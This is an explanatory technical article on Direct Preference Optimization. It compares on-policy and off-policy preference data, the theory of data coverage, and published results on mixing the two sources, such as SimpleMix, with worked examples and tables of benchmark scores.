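# Combining on-policy and off-policy preference data: mixing, weighting and answers the learner cannot reach

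## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and where the answers come from

Preference training comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, has gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers to instructions. Each example in preference training is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The model being trained is called the learner or the policy. A frozen copy of it from before this stage, the reference model, is the baseline for measuring how far the learner has moved.

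The two answers in a preference pair can come from the learner itself, which makes them on-policy, or from people or other models, which makes them off-policy. Developers often want off-policy answers because a stronger model writes better answers than the learner can. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which accepts both kinds without any change to its formula. Open models still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 releases that include it, though he considers it a way to get a good model rather than the best one.

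### How probable an answer is

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

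With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11 nats, one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6.

These sums become large. Answers in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public preference dataset, average 305 tokens. If a 300-token answer averages −0.5 nats per token, a typical token probability of about 0.61, its total is −150 nats, a probability of roughly $10^{-65}$. Another 300-token answer at −1.5 nats per token totals −450 nats. Both are very unlikely because a long answer can be worded in so many ways, but the 300-nat gap means the learner is $e^{300}$ times as likely to write the first.

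Total log-probability and the per-token average can rank answers differently. A 40-token answer at −1.5 nats per token totals −60, so it is far more probable than the 300-token answer at −0.5, which totals −150, even though its tokens are less probable on average. An average can also obscure a few very improbable tokens. If ten tokens in a 300-token answer are at −10 nats each and the other 290 are at −0.5, the average falls only to −0.82, although the learner would almost never generate those ten tokens itself. DPO uses totals, while WPO, a method that weights pairs by how likely the learner is to write them, uses per-token averages.

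### Rewards, preferences and labels

The standard account of preference labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the better answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

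Human labellers are slow and expensive, so most current training sets get their labels from a reward model or from a large language model acting as judge. A reward model is a network that maps a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ to a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it to existing comparisons by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. It can then label new answers cheaply. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), a study of mixing on-policy and off-policy data, sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and used the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

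Other recipes require the chosen answer to meet a minimum score. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to score six answers per prompt. They accepted only answers scoring 5 or 6 as chosen, drew the rejected answer from those scoring at least one point lower, and dropped the prompt if no such pair existed. A rule that simply pairs the best answer with the worst has no minimum score, so the chosen answer may still be bad.

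### From the reward to the DPO loss

Given a reward, the usual goal is to raise it without letting the learner drift too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the learner writes, again in nats. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and because a learner trained on reward alone tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence.

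This problem has an exact solution. Let $q(y)$ stand for an answer's reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Write the KL term as an average and divide everything by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log q(y)\big]$$

The function $q$ is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y q(y)$, repairs that and adds only a constant to the objective. What remains is a KL divergence between the learner and the repaired distribution. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two are equal, so the best policy is

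$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimum therefore rescales the reference model's probabilities. If one answer has a reward 1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at β = 0.5, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and about $10^{43}$ at β = 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, Li and Khashabi used 0.1, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.01. Because the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, an answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Language models seldom assign an exact zero, but an answer that is very improbable under the reference model needs a very large factor to become likely.

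Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible answer, which is out of the question. The way around it is to solve the last equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by the learner $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

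$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began. The loss contains no reward model, and training does not require the learner to generate text. The derivation also does not specify who should write the answers, which in principle would not matter. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the various preference methods all aim at the same optimal policy, but that reaching it would take data covering every answer and unlimited computation. Real datasets hold only a handful of answers per prompt, so the choice of answers affects which policy the learner reaches.

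### What one pair does to the learner

The loss is easier to read in terms of margins. Let the margin $m$ be the learner's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity under the reference model. Rearranging the logarithms gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma\big(-\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big)}_{\text{weight of the pair}}\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

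A step down this gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The sigmoid weights each pair by a value between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the learner's margin grows relative to the reference margin. The β in front scales every pair's gradient equally.

Consider a pair whose chosen answer has a log-probability of −180 nats under the reference model and whose rejected answer has −150. The reference margin is −30: the model began by favouring the wrong answer. With β = 0.1, four possible states of the learner look like this:

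| State of the learner | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Margin minus reference margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | −180 | −150 | −30 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −172 | −158 | −14 | +16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Both down, rejected further | −190 | −176 | −14 | +16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Moved the wrong way | −190 | −140 | −50 | −20 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

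In the second row the loss is already low, yet the learner still gives the rejected answer about a million times the probability of the chosen one, a gap of 14 nats. DPO rewards movement relative to the reference model, so a low loss does not indicate that the learner would now write the chosen answer. The third row has the same loss as the second, although the chosen answer has become less likely since the start. Lambert shows this happening in a real run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widened while the chosen answer's log-probability gradually fell.

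A smaller β makes a pair's weight fall more slowly. At β = 0.01, the second row's shift of 16 nats leaves the weight at 0.46, and bringing it down to 0.17 would take a shift of 160 nats. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss that raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one without this weight, the resulting model answered summarisation prompts by repeating a single word.

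The first row holds for every pair in every dataset. Before the first update the learner and the reference model are identical, so the two margins are equal and the weight is exactly one half, whether the learner or GPT-4 wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues object to this equal weighting and argue that pairs the learner could plausibly have written should count more. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in models that read images, claims that the gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen answer almost no probability, because the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then becomes very large. This is wrong at the start of training, when the numerator is as small as the denominator, so the ratio is one and the weight is one half. The weight falls only after the learner has made the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference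 model did.

### On-policy, off-policy and mixed

An on-policy answer is one that the learner wrote, but the learner changes with every update, and authors disagree about which versions of it count. Li and Khashabi accept answers from either the current learner or its initial checkpoint, the model as it stood before preference training, and note that reinforcement learning traditionally uses a stricter definition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use that stricter definition in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, reserving the term for answers sampled from the current policy and classing replayed answers from earlier versions as off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes an intermediate position, accepting answers from the current model "or a recent checkpoint thereof".

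Some papers use "on-policy" more loosely. The "on-policy" preference dataset of *Tulu 3* (2024) contains answers from both the model being tuned and other models. *P$^2$-DPO* calls an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, whichever model wrote it, so a stronger model's answer can qualify. Even the original DPO recipe is hard to label. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both answers from the reference model, which is on-policy by the definition in *SIMPLEMIX*, yet Li and Khashabi cite DPO as a notable example of off-policy training, since most people who use it train on somebody else's dataset.

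The terms online and offline are distinct from on-policy and off-policy. Offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while online training keeps adding answers from the learner as it changes. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as the special case of online learning where every training answer comes from the current policy. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, a close relative of DPO, and the same set of hyperparameters, changing only whether the answers came from a fixed dataset or from the current learner.

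A broad definition of on-policy data can hide large differences between training runs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers, and varied only how often they updated the model generating the answers to match the model in training. On a standard chat benchmark, the model scored 27.3 before DPO and 53.2 after training on answers from the initial checkpoint. Refreshing the generator every ten updates raised the score to 81.6, and refreshing it at every update raised it to 83.1. With a second judge model, the gap between the two extremes was 22 points instead of 30. All of these runs are on-policy by the *SIMPLEMIX* definition, so readers need to know how old the answers were before they can interpret a claim that on-policy data did or did not help.

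Here, on-policy answers include those from the learner's initial checkpoint as well as the current learner, because most experiments on mixing use the initial checkpoint. Off-policy answers come from another model or a person. Mixed data contain both kinds. The learner may have written both answers in some pairs and neither in others, or a single pair may contain one answer of each kind. The hybrid data of Zhou and colleagues can include pairs with one answer of each kind, because five of the six candidates for each prompt came from the learner's initial checkpoint and one came from GPT-4 Turbo, and the two that formed the pair were chosen by score.

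### The usual dataset and the usual score

Much of the evidence on mixing uses UltraFeedback as its off-policy source. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They chose a pool ranging from open models of about seven billion parameters, such as Alpaca-7B, to GPT-4, so that no one writing style would always go with high quality. Off-policy answers therefore don't always come from a stronger model. Because the four models are drawn evenly from the 17, only about a quarter of the prompts have a GPT-4 answer.

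The usual score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The learner and GPT-4 Turbo each answer every instruction, and a judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the learner's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity. Such judges favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the baseline model's raw win rate against itself was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

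Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. After the correction, the score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts, and the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

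The score also gives a rough idea of how strong the off-policy sources are. Dubois and colleagues list Alpaca-7B at 5.9%, a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.3% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 30.2%. Li and Khashabi measured 24.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a common learner in this literature, before any preference training. Part of UltraFeedback therefore comes from models weaker than this learner. Lanchantin and colleagues got 27.3% for the same model, also before preference training, with different sampling settings, so a difference of two or three points between papers may come from the measurement alone.

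A developer with such a learner might have some pairs of answers written by the learner itself and others written by better models. DPO can train on both sets, and it gives every pair the same weight at the first update. Should the loss treat the two sets alike, and if not, what should determine each pair's weight?

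## What the learner's own answers and other models' answers each contribute

On-policy answers contain the learner's own mistakes, so training against a rejected one changes what the learner writes. A rejected answer from another model may already be so improbable for the learner that making it rarer has no direct effect. But the chosen on-policy answer can be no better than the best one the learner produces. If the learner solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of getting at least one solution is about 0.5% with five samples and 6% with 64. An off-policy answer can supply the solution directly, though it may use a method or style that the learner never uses.

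Early work mostly favoured on-policy data. In 2024 Tajwar and colleagues recommended on-policy sampling and losses that push rejected answers down, and argued that both concentrate the learner's probability on a few good answers. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four datasets and found that online training generally gave better answers for the same KL divergence from the starting model. They tested several explanations, but neither the coverage of the offline data nor the quality of its answers convincingly accounted for the gap. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers was preferred but wrote worse answers. Offline training improved when the data came from a model close to the starting one. Later studies have found that when each source helps depends on the task and the learner.

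### Differences between tasks

Li and Khashabi objected that earlier comparisons had changed the training algorithm along with the data, so they kept DPO fixed and varied only where the preference pairs came from. The off-policy pairs used UltraFeedback answers, the on-policy pairs used the learner's own samples for the same prompts, and the same reward model labelled both. They then sorted the AlpacaEval 2 instructions by category and compared length-controlled win rates in four categories.

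With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner, on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO by 5.72 points in maths and 7.02 in coding, but trailed it by 2.85 points in creative writing and 3.29 in personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi had predicted that on-policy DPO would lead on tasks with objectively correct answers and that the two would differ little on open-ended ones. The on-policy advantage did not grow with the length of the answers, so length does not explain the split.

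These differences are small for a benchmark of 805 instructions. In a category of 100 instructions, a 25% win rate would have a standard error of up to about four points, so the deficits on open-ended tasks in particular could be noise. The maths and coding scores are also based on which answer a judge model preferred, not on whether it was correct.

The two sources nearly tied over the whole benchmark, at 27.3% for on-policy data and 27.9% for off-policy data. The gap stayed below one point with a second learner and with a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The overall score alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either source, although a mixture of the two scored higher than both.

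### Differences between learners

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps, and the better source varied by learner. They trained five models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's answers or two samples from the learner. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labelled both sets, so the labels followed one standard. The table gives length-controlled win rates before training and after one round on each source.

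| Learner | Before | After off-policy round | After on-policy round | Share of comparisons won by the learner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 0.62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 0.40 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.22 |

Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from on-policy data, about three times the 3.14 it gained from off-policy data. Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much from on-policy data as from off-policy data, and on-policy data made the other three learners worse. Llama-3 was also the only one of the five that had already gone through preference training, while the others had only had supervised fine-tuning.

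A second round changed the result for Zephyr. After a first round with off-policy data, it gained another 12.5 points from on-policy data and reached 33.3%, while two on-policy rounds brought it to only 19.2%. Llama-3 did best with on-policy data in both rounds, reaching 44.5%, compared with 40.6% when the first round was off-policy.

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the learner rarely produces answers that the preference model rates highly, so it learns little from its own samples and diverse data help most. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the learner can already find good answers, and data quality matters most. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr entered it after training on off-policy data, and the other models gained less because they were in the first stage.

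They also propose a test for the boundary between the stages:

1. Take a set of prompts (they used 2,000) and sample two answers to each from the learner.
2. Take two off-policy answers to each of the same prompts.
3. Have the preference model compare every on-policy answer with every off-policy one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Train on the source that wins more comparisons.

The test costs about 3.2% as much as one epoch of DPO training. Its result depends on the off-policy dataset and the preference model as well as on the learner, so the same learner can be in different stages relative to different datasets. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons that the learner's answers won. (A caption in the paper defines this number as the off-policy share, but that would reverse the algorithm's recommendations.)

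Across the starting points in both rounds, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. PairRM preferred its answers 58% of the time, yet off-policy data then raised the score by 8.5 points and on-policy data by 5.5. In a length-corrected comparison by GPT-4 Turbo, Zephyr's answers beat the chosen off-policy ones only 46% of the time. A result near one half may therefore depend on the judge and on which off-policy answers are compared.

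The test compares answer quality, but a control by Sun and colleagues suggests that the training stage matters too, because better answers did not always make the better training set. They trained Zephyr on pairs of answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which GPT-4 Turbo preferred to UltraFeedback's chosen answers 58.8% of the time. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, while more training on UltraFeedback added 3.0.

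Sun and colleagues attribute the first-round result to diversity, which they measure as the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. This difference stays near zero when both answers come from Llama-3 and varies much more in UltraFeedback, whose pairs usually come from two different models. It measures contrast within a pair, so the experiment does not establish that variety across the dataset caused the result.

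The threefold gain for Llama-3 also depends on the setup. With SLiC-HF, another loss for preference pairs, the gains were 6.5 points on-policy and 4.4 off-policy. Li and Khashabi found a near tie for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a much larger reward model and a β of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The direction of the effect across learners is more useful than its size. A learner whose answers already beat the available off-policy ones may not need off-policy data. A weaker learner is better off starting with off-policy answers and testing again after a round of training.

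### Answer quality and provenance

Two papers draw opposite conclusions about whether an answer's quality matters more than which model wrote it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that quality matters more. Its experiments start from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt has five answers, drawn from the existing datasets and from Mistral models, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranks them from best to worst.

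On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer step by step raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best one, changing the quality of the rejected answer moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Improving the chosen answer in the first comparison also widened the quality gap within each pair, so a further experiment separated the two factors. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

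The paper also derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected answers come independently from a distribution $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO raises the probability of answers that are more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Two sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies even if they differ greatly where chosen answers are very rare. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the learner imitates the chosen answers. When fixed chosen answers are paired with fresh rejected answers from the learner, DPO with a small β approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers plus a KL penalty. In the UltraFeedback experiment, DPO with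 this pairing scored 37.6%, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone scored 35.8%.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study of preference training in several languages, compared training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's. The learner, EuroLLM-9B, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest reward became the chosen one, and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the mean reward became the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the procedure with answers from another model, aya-3B, and trained EuroLLM-9B on those. This off-policy version gained at most 1.7 points on EuroEval, a collection of language-understanding tests, and often gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the gap between the two versions is explained by which model wrote the answers, rather than by data quality.

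The experiment cannot separate the effect of using off-policy answers from the effect of using worse ones. Aya-3B is a third of the size of the learner, EuroLLM-9B, and scored lower in all seven languages before training, so its answers were probably worse as well as off-policy. It also generated them at a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. At such a low temperature a model writes nearly the same answer each time, which leaves less contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the two kinds of data was also small. When one model trained on all the languages together, its average change was +0.4 points with on-policy data and +0.2 with off-policy data, and the off-policy version did better in Danish and Italian.

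The experiments on chosen-answer quality have the opposite limitation, because they vary quality among answers already in the pool and never compare an answer by the learner with an equally good one by another model. So even if quality has a strong effect, it could also matter which model wrote the answer. Both papers' results would follow if quality were the main factor and aya-3B's answers were worse.

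Other evidence suggests that an answer's source still has some effect of its own. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, making 10% of the data on-policy, with rejected answers sampled from the learner, raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good. When the chosen answers were poor, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The average quality of the chosen answers stayed the same in each comparison, and the first gain is larger than any from changing the quality of the rejected answers. One possible explanation is that the chosen answer should be as good as possible, whoever wrote it, while the rejected answer is most useful when it shows a mistake the learner makes.

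In the second round of Zephyr's training, its own answers raised its length-corrected win rate to 33.3%, while Llama-3's answers raised it to 29.3%, although Llama-3 had the higher win rate at that point (24.6% against 20.8%). Without the length correction, the two results were nearly equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%, so even this comparison is weak evidence that it matters which model wrote the answers. A decisive experiment would match answers from two models on reward, length and contrast within each pair, so that only their source differed.

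### Coverage: which answers the data include

Part of the case for on-policy data is theoretical. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed it through coverage, which measures how well the training data include the answers that a policy might give. They assume that the data come from the reference model, and define coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can exceed the reference model's probability for any answer:

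$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;C$$

A smaller $C$ means better coverage. Global coverage requires the bound to hold for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage if its reward model's scores are bounded.

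For example, suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each. It never writes the third, so the third never appears in the data. If DPO training halves the probabilities of the first two, the remaining 0.5 goes to the third, which could be nonsense. The loss stays the same because the margin between the first two answers has not changed.

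Song and colleagues prove that the learner can fail even if the rewards implied by its probabilities are almost exactly right for the two answers in the data. If both answers are equally good, β is 0.1 and each implied reward is too low by 0.01, the probability of each answer falls to 0.452 and about 9.5% goes to the third answer. The reference model gives that third answer zero probability, so the learner's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

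Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on answers the learner has just written. If the learner began to write the third answer, it would incur the penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the learned reward stays within 20 nats of the reference model, so the data need to cover only policies in that range.

Exact zeros are rare in practice, so global coverage technically holds, but $C$ is so large that the guarantee is useless. The theory identifies a risk but doesn't predict how often it occurs. The offline answers in the proof also come from the reference model and count as on-policy under the broad definition, so the result is about online and offline training rather than the source of the data.

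Answers missing from the data can also become more likely for good reasons. According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a DPO update does not change the probability of an answer that is absent from the data. This cannot be true of neural networks in general, because their answers share parameters. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely answers whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the data contain only the first two and the second is preferred. Training then lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second, which favours the third answer most. If each weight changes by 1, the three probabilities go from one third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, while the unlabelled answer becomes more likely. This is an improvement if the third answer is the best, and a failure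 if it only shares a superficial feature with the preferred one.

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, HyPO, that uses the learner's own answers without labelling them. It applies the DPO loss to offline pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the learner. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On-policy answers can thus help restrain the learner even when all the preferences come from off-policy pairs.

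Coverage need not stay fixed during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed DPO in rounds, with new answers from the current learner in each. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the learner's parameters and those of the best policy after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant at distance $r$, now measured by how well the learner's samples cover the best policy. With $n$ pairs per round and constant and logarithmic factors left out, the error after the next round satisfies

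$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

If the first batch is large enough to bring the learner closer to the best policy, the coverage constant falls, so the next batch of the same size is more informative and reduces the error further. To reach an error of ε, offline training needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C$ is the constant's starting value. On-policy training needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the learner's initial distance from the best policy. With $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 million pairs offline and one million on-policy. The proof assumes a simplified model with fixed features and a labeller that follows the true preferences, so these numbers are useful only for comparing the two methods.

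In the accompanying experiments, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, while three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. In a separate summarisation experiment, the "off-policy" baseline reused the learner's own first-round answers. The model trained on those answers levelled off early and then declined, while the one trained on fresh answers kept improving. That result shows the value of refreshing the data, but it is not evidence against using answers from a stronger model.

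The same theory gives a reason to use other models' answers. Both kinds of training need roughly $C$ pairs before they make any progress, because a learner that almost never writes good answers almost never gets to compare them. When the data come from another model, that model's coverage, which may be better, replaces the learner's in the offline bound. Kim and colleagues also show that drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to be informative, and half from the current learner, removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

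The bound concerns the answers that the best policy would give. An answer that is improbable under that policy adds almost nothing to coverage, however highly a judge rates it, so a stronger model does not automatically provide better coverage in this sense.

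## Mixing the two sources: ratio, filtering and pairing

The simplest way to use both kinds of answer is to put them in one dataset and leave the DPO loss unchanged. Li and Khashabi call this SimpleMix. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the learner's initial checkpoint. They used a temperature of 0.7 and restricted sampling to the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.
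2. Take two answers by other models to each prompt from a public dataset.
3. Score all the answers with one reward model. Within each source, make the highest-scoring answer chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected.
4. Draw pairs from the two sources with equal probability, keeping the total number of pairs the same as in a single-source run.
5. Train for one epoch with ordinary DPO. They used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method they compared.

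Step 3 discards the labels that came with the public dataset because they may not match the reward model's preferences. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen answer had the higher reward in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model may be wrong about some of the other pairs, but a developer who keeps the old labels for one half of the data and uses a reward model for the other half still trains the learner on two different standards.

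Li and Khashabi probably take both answers in a pair from the same source, though they do not say so explicitly. They define the training set as the union of an on-policy set and an off-policy set, and when they filter the off-policy data, they select whole pairs before mixing. But they also write that they sample the chosen and rejected answers from the two sources with equal probability. If that applied to each answer independently, half of the pairs would contain one answer from each source.

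### Results on two learners and two datasets

Li and Khashabi tested SimpleMix on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback or from HelpSteer2, a dataset with answers from Nemotron models, Mixtral and human annotators. The table gives length-controlled win rates as percentages. HyPO and DPO-Mix-P are more complex methods that use the learner's own samples during training.

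| Method | Tulu-3, UltraFeedback | Tulu-3, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| SimpleMix | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

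The paper's abstract reports average gains of 6.03 points over single-source DPO and 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, but these averages are for Tulu-3 alone. For Llama-3.1 the gains were about 3.0 and 1.8 points, and across all four columns they were about 4.5 and 2.4.

SimpleMix still came first in all four columns. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 28% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so SimpleMix's 1.5-point lead over HyPO on Llama-3.1 with UltraFeedback is weak evidence on its own. The consistency across columns and the much larger lead on Tulu-3 are stronger evidence.

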